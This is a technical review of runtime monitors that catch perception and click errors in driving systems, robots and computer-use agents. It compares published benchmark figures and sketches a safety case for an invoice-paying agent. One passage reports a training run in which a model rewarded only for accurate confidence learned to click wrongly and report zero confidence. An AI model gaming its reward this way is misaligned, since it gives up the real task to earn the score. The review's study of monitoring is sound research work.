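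To train it, the researchers ran a public object detector on several thousand street images and recorded the conditions in which it missed an object. The software then sorted the conditions into groups, each with a typical example called a prototype. If *d* is the distance between the current conditions and a prototype, and *σ* measures how spread out the group is, the degree of membership is

*μ* = 1 / (1 + *d*²/*σ*²).

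Membership is 1 at the prototype and 0.5 at a distance of *σ*. This gradual membership makes the monitor "fuzzy". Each group has a rule that predicts a miss or no miss for conditions close to its prototype.

The software found ten groups and rated two as unreliable. The prototype image for one showed a very dark city street on a clear night. An engineer can read such a rule, look at the example image and exclude those conditions from the operational design domain.

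The researchers then compared the fuzzy monitor with three common classifiers trained on the same data, and with random alarms. They scored each on all missed objects and on hazardous misses alone, meaning missed cars in the area directly ahead.

| Monitor | Safety gain, all misses | Availability cost, all misses | Safety gain, hazardous misses | Availability cost, hazardous misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
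| Random | 0.202 | 0.236 | 0.0015 | 0.431 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.185 | 0.208 | 0.0022 | 0.391 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.206 | 0.0011 | 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.0048 | 0.769 |
| Fuzzy | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.032 |

The fuzzy monitor had the lowest safety gain in both tests and caught none of the hazardous misses, although according to the abstract it improved safety more than the other monitors. It did preserve availability, as the abstract also claims, because it hardly ever raised an alarm. The published figures imply that it caught about 4% of all misses and flagged 2.5% of the images that the detector handled correctly.

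Salvi and colleagues argue that little safety was left to gain because they had already excluded the unreliable conditions. But in the remaining conditions, the neural network caught most of the hazardous misses (its figures correspond to 11 of 13), while also flagging about 77% of the other images. Thirteen misses are too few for a reliable ranking.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the researchers apparently did not test every monitor on the same images. If they had, safety gain and residual hazard would add up to the same total for every monitor, but for all misses the totals range from 0.40 to 0.47.

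The inputs may be a bigger problem than the choice of classifier. Naive Bayes caught about 39% of all misses but also flagged about 40% of the correctly handled images, which is no better than chance. Weather and brightness may predict how often a detector fails but not which images it will get wrong. The runway monitor that checked operating conditions had the same difficulty.

Operating conditions are more useful for estimating failure rates than for runtime monitoring, because an estimate requires only that the rate differs between conditions, while a monitor has to pick out individual errors. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) keeps a separate estimate for each combination of conditions, since one overall rate can hide a weakness in, say, heavy rain.

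### Robots that learn one task

Sentinel, which Agia and colleagues published in 2024, monitors a robot in two ways. A robot often plans a short series of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. Sentinel's first component, STAC, compares the overlapping parts and treats a large difference as a sign of erratic behaviour. The second uses a vision-language model to check whether the robot is still making progress with the task.

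*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces a monitor called FIPER and compares it with STAC. FIPER measures how unfamiliar the camera image is, using features that the robot's own model extracts from it. It also samples many possible movements and measures their entropy. It raises an alarm only if both measurements have been high over a short period.

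The test covered five tasks: sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object in simulation, and folding a rope and pushing a chair with real robots. To provoke failures, the researchers changed conditions such as the block size or the chair's starting position. They set the thresholds using only successful attempts, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one.

In the table, accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful attempts not flagged, so random guessing would score 0.5 on average. The alarm time is a fraction of the task's time limit.

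| Monitor | Accuracy | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|
| STAC | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Image novelty alone | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Movement entropy alone | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| FIPER (both must be high) | 0.78 | 0.30 |

FIPER missed 9% of failures and raised a false alarm in 35% of successful attempts. With a stricter threshold, it missed 28% and raised false alarms in 16%. When either signal alone could trigger the alarm, the monitor missed no failures but flagged 95% of successful attempts.

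FIPER is the clearest example here of two combined signals outperforming either one alone, but most of the evidence comes from the chair task. FIPER scored 0.96 on that task and movement entropy alone scored 0.80, while both averaged 0.70 across the three simulated tasks. The chair task had only 20 test attempts, about seven of them failures, so different verdicts on two to four attempts could account for the gap.

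STAC scored 0.88 on the chair task and 0.71 on the T-shaped object task, both of which used recordings from the Sentinel study. It averaged about 0.60 on the other three tasks. Römer and colleagues point out that those tasks give the robot several good options, such as which block to pick up first. The plans can vary widely while the robot is choosing, and STAC can wrongly count this variation as uncertainty.

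### Robots that follow many instructions

FIPER monitors a robot model trained on a single task. A vision-language-action model follows written instructions for many tasks, and nobody can collect failure examples for each one. *SAFE* (2025) therefore trains one detector on hidden states from successful and failed attempts at some tasks, then tests it on others.

The study used three such models in simulation (OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST) and π0-FAST on a real robot arm. The real tests covered 13 tasks, including closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth, each with 30 successful and 30 failed attempts. In each round of testing, the researchers kept three of these tasks out of the training data. The table gives the AUROC for telling failed attempts from successful ones.

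| Monitor | Simulation, new tasks | Real robot, familiar tasks | Real robot, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token uncertainty (best version) | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Spread of ten sampled movements | 0.71 | – | – |
| STAC with one sample per plan | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Nearest stored hidden states (cosine distance) | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| *SAFE*'s trained detector | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.64 |

Detectors that read hidden states did better on average than token uncertainty, which was close to chance on the real robot. The simulation averages for token uncertainty and STAC leave out models without the necessary outputs, so small differences in that column mean little. With ten samples, however, STAC was the best monitor for π0-FAST on new simulated tasks, at 0.85, but scored only 0.48 for π0. The original version of STAC used 256 samples, which would be too slow for models of this size. Even ten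 samples slowed the two π0 models by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, while *SAFE*'s detector added less than a millisecond.

The detector often raised the alarm before the point in the video where a person judged that the robot needed help. For π0-FAST in simulation, it predicted 40% of failures after the first step. The robot had hardly moved, so the detector was presumably responding to the task or the starting scene rather than to a mistake. Such a warning could help a company decide whether to start a task, but it can't reveal an error that happens later.

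The researchers set the alarm threshold by applying conformal prediction to successful attempts at familiar tasks, which should limit the false alarm rate. On new tasks, where a general-purpose robot most needs a monitor, the false alarm rate exceeded the limit in three of the five settings.

### Why the results disagree

*SAFE* found hidden states more informative than output uncertainty, while Advani and colleagues found that hidden states added nothing beyond a model's outputs. These results are compatible because *SAFE* compared a detector trained on labelled failures with uncertainty scores that were not trained to predict failure, whereas Advani and colleagues trained their output monitor in the same way as their probe. *SAFE* did not test a detector trained on the robot's planned movements, so part of its detector's advantage may come from the training rather than from the hidden states.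 A company that uses a model through an API, without access to its hidden states, could still train a monitor on the model's outputs.

Some tests also reward a monitor for detecting novelty when they are meant to measure how well it detects errors. Ferreira and colleagues warn against this confusion. From their description of the method, Grewal and colleagues appear to have counted false alarms only on sunny laps driven by a sound network, though their paper elsewhere describes precision as measured in abnormal conditions. If so, false alarms during safe driving in snow would not count against a monitor, and one that merely recognised snow could score perfectly in extreme weather. The faulty networks are a better test because the weather is the same whether or not the car fails. On that test, SelfOracle's miss rate rose from 5% to 43%. On VAD, image novelty was no better than chance.

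A monitor can also score well by recognising the situations in which failures are common. Advani and colleagues tried to predict when VAD's path would end pointing more than 10 degrees away from the human driver's. The driving command alone predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.795, because they are rare on straight roads and common in turns. On sharp bends, where most of these errors happen, every monitor was near chance.

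The length of an attempt can mislead in a similar way. In one of *SAFE*'s simulated benchmarks, a successful attempt stops as soon as the robot finishes, but a failed one runs to the time limit. A monitor that only measured elapsed time would seem perfect, so *SAFE* compared all attempts at a task after the same number of steps. Römer and colleagues found that monitors that add up their scores over a whole attempt benefit from the same difference in length and raise the alarm late.

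The way settings are chosen also affects the results. Grewal and colleagues tried 63 dropout settings and 30 ensembles and reported the three best of each. They used the best configuration from earlier papers for SelfOracle and ThirdEye, so the ensembles had more chances to do well. They also gave every monitor the alarm threshold that worked best on the test failures. FIPER's developers chose every monitor's time window and threshold type on the same five tasks they used for the comparison. *SAFE* chose its settings on familiar tasks before testing on new ones, and Advani and colleagues used only training data. The lower scores in these last two studies are probably a better guide to how a monitor will perform in new conditions.

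Detectors sometimes do better on real tasks than on simulated ones. FIPER's accuracy was about 0.9 on the two real tasks and 0.7 in simulation. *SAFE*'s detector did slightly better on familiar real tasks than on familiar simulated ones, and its score fell sharply only on new real tasks. When π0-FAST failed in simulation, the arm typically moved into a strange position outside the camera's view, so a detector could learn that pattern from a few tasks. Failures on the real robot were more varied. Detection may therefore depend more on how closely new failures resemble those in the training data than on whether they are real.

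Model size limits which methods a study can include. Each network in the driving ensembles is less than 5 megabytes, and five of them together needed only 2.5 milliseconds per image, less than any other monitor in that comparison. Ensembles of large models need far more memory and computation. *SAFE*, the comparison whose models most resemble today's AI agents, tested neither dropout nor ensembles, so it leaves out the method that did best on the small driving network.

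## Comparisons in computer-use agents

Computer-use agents also run on models that are too large for ensembles, so comparisons mostly use signals from a single model. The broadest comparison is ARGUS, a benchmark that Kumar and colleagues published in June 2026. It tests 27 methods on four models with public weights, and eight of those methods on three commercial models. Each test has one instruction, one screenshot and one click.

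### Hidden states lead on open models

Two of the open models are general vision-language models, the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. The other two, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and POINTS-GUI-G-8B, had extra training in clicking. Of the datasets, ScreenSpot-V2 covers everyday apps and websites, ScreenSpot-Pro covers dense professional software, and OSWorld-G and UI-Vision cover other desktop screens. Depending on the model and dataset, between 15% and 96% of clicks hit the target.

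The researchers used a random fifth of each dataset to fit the methods that need fitting, tested all methods on the rest, and repeated this 50 times. For each type of method, the table gives the average and range of 16 AUROCs, each from the best method of that type on one combination of model and dataset.

| Signal | Average AUROC | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states (probes and distances) | 0.83 | 0.76–0.89 |
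| Confidence and agreement combined | 0.78 | 0.70–0.87 |
| Attention | 0.77 | 0.69–0.85 |
| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.66–0.87 |
| Agreement among repeated clicks | 0.73 | 0.51–0.82 |
| Reworded instructions or altered screenshots | 0.68 | 0.57–0.77 |
| Stated confidence and P(True) | 0.63 | 0.52–0.72 |

Hidden-state methods scored highest in 13 of the 16 combinations and trailed the best method by less than 0.01 in two others. In the remaining combination, UI-TARS on ScreenSpot-V2, the best hidden-state method reached 0.76, compared with 0.84 for a score that combines the model's confidence in its click with the share of repeated clicks that land nearby.

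The two trained probes and the relative Mahalanobis distance account for this lead. The other two hidden-state methods did much worse. Averaging all five methods, instead of taking the best, leaves the group ahead in only one of the 16 combinations. A developer with access to hidden states therefore still has to choose carefully how to use them.

The probes also had an advantage over most of the other methods because they were trained on labelled correct and incorrect clicks by the same model on the same dataset. Kumar and colleagues did not test a probe trained on one dataset on another, so their consistent results show that retraining a probe works in many settings, but not that a trained probe will work on a different program. The robot detector in *SAFE* lost much of its accuracy on new tasks.

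Refitting a probe took few labels on ScreenSpot-Pro, which has 1,581 screenshots. The best probe for the larger Qwen model scored 0.888 when trained on a tenth of the data and 0.893 when trained on half. But a tenth of the data is about 158 clicks, and this model gets more than half of its clicks wrong, so the probe had nearly 90 errors to learn from. The same number of clicks from an agent that misses one in 100 would include only one or two errors.

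The benchmark does not report miss rates at a fixed threshold. As a rough guide, if the scores of right and wrong clicks followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.89, the highest in the table, would mean that an alarm that catches 90% of wrong clicks also flags about a third of right ones.

### Does the best method stay the best?

A company that has found a good method for one program would like to use it in the next. To see whether it can, Kumar and colleagues ranked the methods by AUROC in each combination and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation,

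*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of methods and *d* is the difference between a method's two ranks. It is 1 if the order is the same, about 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| What changes | Pairs of rankings | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset, with the same open model | 24 | 0.79 |
| The open model, with the same dataset | 24 | 0.69 |
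| From the larger Qwen to a commercial model, with the same dataset | 12 | 0.08 |

The highest correlation, 0.97, was between POINTS-GUI-G's rankings on OSWorld-G and ScreenSpot-Pro. Some of the agreement among open models arises because the 27 methods include near-duplicates that always rank side by side and a few that do badly almost everywhere. But when the researchers kept only the eight methods that also work on commercial models, the open models' rankings on the same dataset still had an average correlation of 0.62, so comparing fewer methods does not fully explain the drop to 0.08.

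The correlations vary widely around their average of 0.08. On UI-Vision, the ranking for Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost matched the larger Qwen's (0.88), while on OSWorld-G, the ranking for GPT-5.4 was nearly the reverse (−0.76). With only 12 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from −0.22 to 0.37. Rankings also exaggerate small differences. All eight methods scored between 0.65 and 0.74 for GPT-5.4 on ScreenSpot-Pro, so minor changes could reorder them with little effect on how many errors a monitor catches.

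Results on one commercial model don't predict results on another well either, with an average correlation of 0.13 across models and datasets. Kumar and colleagues recommend reusing a method on a new dataset only if the model stays the same, and retesting the methods when the model or the interface changes. A vendor's update to its model would count as a change.

A method that works on several datasets can fail on another, even with the same model. Agreement among repeated clicks scored between 0.73 and 0.78 for the larger Qwen on three datasets but 0.51, about chance, on ScreenSpot-Pro. The paper links the drop to the model's size, but size does not explain why the drop appeared on only one dataset. The larger model was also compressed to 4 bits per weight, so comparing it with the smaller Qwen does not isolate the effect of size.

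### When stated confidence wins

The table gives the AUROC on the commercial models for stated confidence, using the better of two ways of asking for it, and for agreement, meaning the share of five repeated clicks that landed within 50 pixels of the main one. One of these two signals was the best of the eight methods in every row.

| Model and dataset | Clicks on target | Stated confidence | Agreement |
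|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, ScreenSpot-V2 | 87.0% | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4, ScreenSpot-Pro | 36.7% | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.4, OSWorld-G | 66.7% | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.4, UI-Vision | 48.5% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, ScreenSpot-V2 | 45.2% | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, ScreenSpot-Pro | 34.1% | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OSWorld-G | 36.3% | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, UI-Vision | 36.9% | 0.52 | 0.65 |
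| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ScreenSpot-V2 | 44.7% | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ScreenSpot-Pro | 31.3% | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OSWorld-G | 31.1% | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, UI-Vision | 44.4% | 0.74 | 0.79 |

Each signal scored higher in six comparisons, though stated confidence led by less than 0.01 for GPT-5.4 on UI-Vision. Three of the comparisons where stated confidence led were for Gemini, including the one where it scored 0.97, the highest score in the benchmark. On that dataset, Gemini's stated confidence was nearly always very high or very low. Of its 273 clicks, 125 had an average risk score of 0.06 and were right 95% of the time, while the other 148 had a risk score of 1 and were right 2% of the time. An alarm threshold between the two groups would miss about 6 of the 151 wrong clicks (4%) and flag about 3 of the 122 right ones (2.5%).

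Kumar and colleagues treat this as a genuine signal, but their own notes contain a reason to doubt it. Gemini left out the confidence figure in about half of its replies overall, yet 273 of the 300 screenshots in this test have a score. If the software assigned the maximum risk to replies without a figure, the score would mainly detect incomplete replies. Kumar and colleagues don't say in the paper whether it did.

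Many of the errors may also have little to do with perception. Gemini hit 45% of the targets on ScreenSpot-V2, while the small Qwen model hit 88%. In about 10% of its replies that included a click, Gemini gave one coordinate as a fraction of the screen and the other on a scale up to 1,000. A developer would fix this mismatch in the software rather than build a monitor to catch it.

The test setup also made the commercial models less accurate than they are in normal use, because they had only one attempt and no tools. GPT-5.4 scored 36.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro here, but it scores 85.4% when it can crop and enlarge the screenshot. The errors that remain after zooming may be harder for a monitor to catch, or at least different. Newer models have since replaced all three, and GPT-6 Astra scores 93% on the same benchmark, which leaves far fewer errors to study.

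Under the bell-curve assumption used above, GPT-5.4's best score on ScreenSpot-Pro would mean flagging about 65% of the right clicks to catch 90% of the wrong ones. Simple averages of two scores beat the best single method in 10 of 36 trials on commercial models and 19 of 64 on open ones. These counts understate the practical value of averaging, because the researchers picked the best single method for each test in hindsight, which a company setting up a new monitor can't do.

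### Near misses and click regions

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the methods could rank wrong clicks by how far they missed, measured as the distance from the target's centre divided by the square root of the target's area. The method that ranked misses best was also the best at detecting errors in only 2 of the 16 open combinations. For the invoice agent, distance would be a bad measure of harm, because a near miss can land on "Pay now".

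Distance is more useful for marking the area around a click where the target probably lies. The researchers used conformal prediction to draw a circle that should contain the target's centre in 90% of cases. The simplest version gives every circle the same radius, chosen so that 90% of held-out clicks fell within that distance of the target's centre. A weighted version divides each held-out click's distance by the click's uncertainty score and finds the value *q* that 90% of the results do not exceed. A new click with uncertainty *u* then gets a radius of *qu*, so less certain clicks get larger circles.

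The paper's summary says that weighting can shrink the circles by 40–60% when the uncertainty score is well calibrated. The examples in its results section show smaller reductions, of 20% to 35%:

| Model and dataset | Same radius for all | Weighted radius | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| POINTS-GUI-G, OSWorld-G | 743 px | 481 px | 35% |
| UI-TARS, ScreenSpot-Pro | 1,469 px | 1,076 px | 27% |
| Larger Qwen, OSWorld-G | 837 px | 620 px | 26% |
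| Larger Qwen, ScreenSpot-Pro | 1,124 px | 900 px | 20% |

All of these circles are too large to protect a button. "Pay now" begins 76 pixels from the centre of "Save draft", so even the smallest circle in the table would cover both buttons and probably much of the form. Even on the easy screens of ScreenSpot-V2, the unweighted circles had radii of 132 to 269 pixels.

The circles can also cover fewer targets than intended. On the open models, coverage for both versions stayed within about one percentage point of the intended level. For Gemini on ScreenSpot-Pro, circles meant to cover 95%, 90% and 80% of targets covered 92.6%, 88.4% and 79.5%. These circles were unweighted, so the shrinking did not cause the shortfall, although according to the paper, weighted circles can lose coverage too.

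The researchers suspect that the held-out clicks differed from the test clicks. A simpler explanation is that their formula omits the usual correction for a small sample, which divides by *n* + 1 instead of *n*. If this test used 300 screenshots, like Gemini's test on ScreenSpot-V2, each held-out set had 60, and the expected coverage would be 57/61, 54/61 and 48/61, or 93.4%, 88.5% and 78.7%, which is close to what they found. A company with few held-out clicks should include the correction before looking for other causes.

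### Spread of clicks, a tested threshold and deferral

ARGUS leaves the click-spread score from *SafeGround* (February 2026) out of its main comparison because the score needs about ten samples and the benchmark collected five. *SafeGround* tested six small open models on ScreenSpot-Pro. When the score was too high, the software passed the task to Gemini 3 Pro, which hit 53.3% of the targets on its own. The last column below gives the whole system's accuracy under the strictest listed error limit that each model could meet.

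| Model | AUROC, click spread | AUROC, token probability | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holo1.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 52.4% | 58.7% |
| GUI-Actor-2.5VL-7B | 0.78 | – | 45.7% | 55.2% |
| GUI-Actor-2VL-7B | 0.82 | – | 40.8% | 55.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.78 | 41.6% | 53.7% |
| Holo1.5-3B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 45.5% | 53.4% |
| GTA1-7B | 0.63 | 0.61 | 46.9% | 53.1% |

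The spread of clicks beat token probability wherever the researchers could measure both. *SafeGround* and ARGUS both tested UI-TARS-1.5-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro, which allows a rough comparison between click spread and probes on hidden states. Token probability scored 0.78 in each, so the two setups seem similar. Click spread scored 0.80 in *SafeGround*, while the best probe in ARGUS scored 0.88. A probe is probably the better choice for a developer who has the model's hidden states and some labelled clicks, and unlike click spread, it does not need ten runs of the model for every click.

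The spread also depends on how much randomness the developer allows in the samples. For Holo1.5-3B, the AUROC was 0.68 at a low setting and 0.81 at the setting used in the main tests. *SafeGround* acknowledges that the score is less informative for models that give nearly the same answer every time.

To set the threshold, *SafeGround* uses a method called Learn-Then-Test. The conformal threshold described earlier limits the share of errors that the monitor misses. Learn-Then-Test, as used here, limits the share of accepted clicks that are wrong. For each possible threshold, the software counts the *n* held-out clicks that it would accept and the *X* of them that are wrong. It then calculates the highest true error rate that is still plausible, meaning the largest *R* for which

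Pr(Binomial(*n*, *R*) ≤ *X*) ≥ 0.05.

If 3 of 300 accepted clicks are errors, the observed error rate is 1%, but this upper bound is about 2.6%. The software uses the most permissive threshold whose bound is within the company's limit.

The method is meant to keep the error rate within the limit with 95% confidence. However, the published algorithm tries every threshold and keeps the most permissive one that passes, without correcting for the number of attempts. A threshold can therefore pass by luck, so the real confidence may be lower than 95%. In the paper's tests, the average error rate stayed below the limit.

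The limits were loose. The strictest one in the deferral tests allowed 34% of accepted clicks to be wrong, and GTA1 could not meet any of the listed limits below 46%. ARGUS reported the same problem with a related method. On ScreenSpot-V2, every score could meet a 20% limit, but on ScreenSpot-Pro only the strongest scores, such as the two probes, could. A company can at least learn from such a test, before it deploys the agent, that its limit cannot be met.

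Deferral raised every model's accuracy, but the paper's claim of a consistent gain over Gemini alone is too strong. Holo1.5-7B with deferral beat Gemini by 5.4 percentage points. The gain for Holo1.5-3B was 0.2 points, or about two screenshots, and GTA1 with deferral did slightly worse than Gemini. Holo1.5-7B gained the most although it was already nearly as accurate as Gemini, presumably because the two models make different mistakes. Even the best system missed 41% of the targets, and the error limit did not apply to Gemini's clicks.

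### Training for confidence and zooming in

A developer can also train the model to state its confidence more accurately. *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents HyperClick, a model that states its confidence with every click. During training it receives one reward for hitting the target and another for accurate confidence. The confidence reward is 1 − (*ĉ* − *C*)², where *ĉ* is the stated confidence and *C* is the desired value. *C* is 1 for a click at the centre of the target, falls towards the edges and is 0 outside.

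On ScreenSpot-Pro, HyperClick's expected calibration error was 0.25, well below the 0.48 to 0.63 of three comparison models but still too high to derive a probability of error from its stated confidence. This may be partly due to the training target, which assigns a confidence of only about 0.14 to a click just inside the middle of a button's edge, even though that click works as well as one at the centre. The main results also omit AUROC, so they do not show how well HyperClick's confidence separates right clicks from wrong ones.

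In one training experiment, Zhang and colleagues rewarded the model only for accurate confidence, and it learned to click in the wrong place and report a confidence of 0. Its accuracy on ScreenSpot-V2 fell to 2.1%. A team that judges its agent partly by how well it predicts its own errors also has to keep rewarding correct actions.

*UI-Zoomer* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty to decide when to zoom in on a screenshot. It runs the model to get eight boxes around the target, then adds the average overlap between the boxes to the average token confidence. If the sum is high enough, it accepts the box that agrees with most of the others. Otherwise it crops the screenshot around the boxes, with a wider crop if they are scattered, and runs the model once more on the enlarged crop.

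Zooming in raised accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro by 8.6 to 13.4 percentage points for four models. With UI-Venus-7B, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 61.8%. Without zooming, at least one of eight samples hit the target on only 58.2% of the screens, so zooming did better than a perfect choice among those eight samples would have.

On the easier ScreenSpot-V2, however, zooming in on nearly every screenshot almost doubled the running time and made the models less accurate than not zooming at all, because the crop removed context they had been using. The uncertainty check is therefore worth having even when a second look takes little time. Tang and colleagues tuned its threshold separately for each model and benchmark, and a company would have to do the same for its own program. Zooming also failed when several similar icons sat close together, because higher resolution did not help the models tell them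 apart.

### What changes over many steps

All four studies test single clicks, while a real task may need dozens. Suppose an agent gets 5% of its clicks wrong, and its monitor misses 20% of the wrong clicks and flags 10% of the right ones. The chance of an undetected error is then 1% per click. Over a task of 50 clicks, the chance of at least one undetected error is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, if errors are independent and every alarm leads to a correction. The task would produce nearly five false alarms on average. To keep undetected errors to 1% of tasks, the monitor could miss only about 0.4% of the wrong clicks.

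This calculation overstates the risk from harmless errors. If a click lands on an empty part of the page, nothing happens, and the agent can see from the next screenshot that it has to try again. But the calculation understates the risk from errors that leave the agent on a plausible page. Suppose the invoice agent opens the wrong supplier's record on its third click, because two suppliers have similar names. It then fills in the form, finding every field and button without difficulty. Repeated samples agree, the token probabilities are high and the hidden states look normal. The monitor reports low risk for the next 47 clicks, all of which hit their targets, but the invoice ends up under the wrong supplier.

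The probability that a whole task goes right is

P(step 1 right) × P(step 2 right, given step 1 right) × …

The agent's confidence at step 10 can stand in for the tenth factor only if the first nine steps were right. After an undetected error, high confidence may only show that the agent is good at carrying out the wrong task. Averaging confidence over the whole task would make this problem worse, because many confident clicks would outweigh the one doubtful click that put the agent on the wrong page.

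Zhang and colleagues point out that overconfident planning decisions can spread errors over several steps, but they have not extended their training to planning. Thresholds from single-click tests have a related weakness, because the benchmarks' screenshots don't come from the agent's own earlier mistakes. The tests therefore don't measure how the monitor performs after the agent makes a mistake.

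Comparing the saved draft with the original invoice avoids some of these problems. This check can catch a wrong supplier no matter which click caused the error, and it only has to run once per invoice, which limits false alarms.

### The missing comparison with external monitors

None of these studies tests a check that is separate from the agent's own model, such as a critic that reviews an action before it runs, a lookup in the accessibility tree or a judge of the resulting screen. All 27 methods in ARGUS rely on the agent's own model. Even those that reword the instruction or alter the screenshot have the same model answer again. *SafeGround* uses a second model to take over doubtful clicks, but not to judge them. Kumar and colleagues list four earlier approaches to uncertainty in clicking, which also take their signals from the clicking model. The studies therefore give no miss rate or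 false alarm rate for separate checks, and can't show whether any of them catches more errors than the agent's own confidence.

A direct comparison would need an agent working in copies of real programs that the researchers can reset. At each step, the software would hold back the proposed action while every monitor scores it:

- the agent's token probabilities, its stated confidence and the spread of ten sampled clicks;
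- a probe on its hidden states, if the model is open;
- a lookup of the element under the click;
- a critic from the same model family and one from another family, each tested with the agent's screenshot and with a new one at full resolution;
- a small screen-watching model like NightWatch.

The software would then carry out the action, and a judge would assess the resulting screen. The test should use the program's own records, rather than another model, to determine whether the action was right, because grading with a model would favour monitors that make the same mistakes as that model.

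Researchers would set every monitor to the same false alarm rate, such as 5%, using separate data, and then compare the miss rates. Monitors that learn from labelled errors should all get the same number of them, because otherwise the test partly measures differences in training data, as happened with the probes in ARGUS. The test should include shrunken screenshots, stale frames, pop-ups and changed layouts as well as clear, current screens.

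The results need to separate misplaced clicks from wrong decisions, because a lookup can catch only the misplaced clicks. A single average would depend mostly on how many errors of each kind the test happened to contain.

The overlap between the monitors' misses matters just as much. If the agent's own uncertainty misses 40% of errors and the lookup misses 30%, the two together could miss anywhere from none to 30%. If their misses were independent, they would miss 12%. Finding the actual figure requires testing both on the same errors.

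The experiment would be large but feasible. With 400 errors in each condition, the researchers could measure a miss rate of 20% to within about 4 percentage points. An agent that gets one action in 15 wrong would need about 6,000 actions per condition to produce 400 errors. The researchers could save effort by choosing difficult screens, but would then have to measure the false alarm rate on ordinary ones.

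A second round would test the monitors on whole tasks, with alarms and fallbacks switched on, and count harmful outcomes, completed tasks and interruptions. The monitor with the lowest miss rate per click might not perform best here, for example if its alarms come only after the agent has made a payment.

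## Building the monitor into a safety case

A company can't wait for that experiment to decide whether its invoice agent may pay suppliers, so it has to use the evidence it has. A safety case sets out how far that evidence supports the claim that the agent is safe enough, and where evidence is missing.

### Safety cases for general AI systems

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of their use for the most capable AI systems. AI developers have adopted the structure, but mostly to address hazards other than misread images.

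*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a model cannot perform some harmful task, which developers support by testing what the model can do. Such a claim doesn't suit the invoice agent, which has to be able to pay and causes harm when it makes a payment after misreading the screen. Lee and colleagues also propose four reusable argument patterns, for newly discovered capabilities, comparison with an existing system, model updates and risk thresholds, but none is specific to perception. The templates they mention for learned sensors and safety monitors come from earlier work on autonomous vehicles.

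*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety case for a company, RobotCorp, that uses a coding agent built on Gemini 2.5. The top claim is that the agent, including any updates, has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. The case supports a funding decision, so the argument is only that RobotCorp could show the agent to be safe once it has built the controls and collected the evidence. The invoice company could copy the time limit and the use of "defeaters", which are records of what would undo a claim. But the car industry is the better model for perception, because writing code depends much less on reading images.

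### The argument for the invoice agent

The hazard is that the agent makes a wrong payment because it misread the screen or acted on an outdated one. A payment is wrong if it goes to the wrong account, has the wrong amount or lacks approval. Suppose the agent handles 500 invoices a day, with about 20 clicks each. The top claim is:

*Within its operational design domain, the agent makes such a payment on fewer than 1 in 100,000 invoices.*

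At this pace, the company is promising less than one wrong payment in 200 working days. The argument needs five smaller claims.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor detects degraded sensing and misreadings | Miss rates on the agent's own errors, with separate tests for shrunken screenshots, stale frames and pop-ups | A new model makes different errors |
| It detects them in time | Logged times from the screen change to the alarm and from the alarm to the block | The click reaches the program first |
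| The fallback is safe | Trials that trigger an alarm at every step, including just after "Pay now"; known errors in the clerk's queue | The clerk approves out of habit |
| The monitor does not fail with the agent | A list of shared inputs, models and software; tests of both on the same errors | Both use the same stale screenshot |
| Conditions stay within the operational design domain | Logs of program version, resolution, zoom and layout | The vendor moves a button without changing the version number |

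A late alarm has to count as a miss, which is also why US regulators asked Tesla to time each step of its warnings. If the monitor detects 80% of harmful clicks but 5% of those alarms come too late, its effective miss rate rises from 20% to 24%.

The fourth subclaim partly overlaps with the first. If the company measures the miss rate on this agent's own errors, the result already includes cases where the same stale screenshot misled both the agent and the monitor. The list of shared inputs still helps predict what will happen in conditions the test left out.

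For the last subclaim, the company needs conditions that software can measure. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) defines such conditions for a self-parking car. For example, it divides fog into five bands by visibility, from above 1,610 metres to below 60 metres. A Bayesian network, which models how probabilities depend on one another, then uses the current measurements to estimate how likely the object detector is to work.

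In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose monitoring every assumption behind a safety guarantee. Their example is an underwater robot that follows a pipeline. Engineers can prove that the robot will avoid obstacles, but the proof assumes, among other things, that its sonar readings are accurate to within a set limit. If an assumption is violated, the proof no longer applies, though the robot won't necessarily crash. Assumptions about the same component tend to fail together, because one blurry sonar image can make the robot both overlook an obstacle and misjudge its distance from the pipeline.

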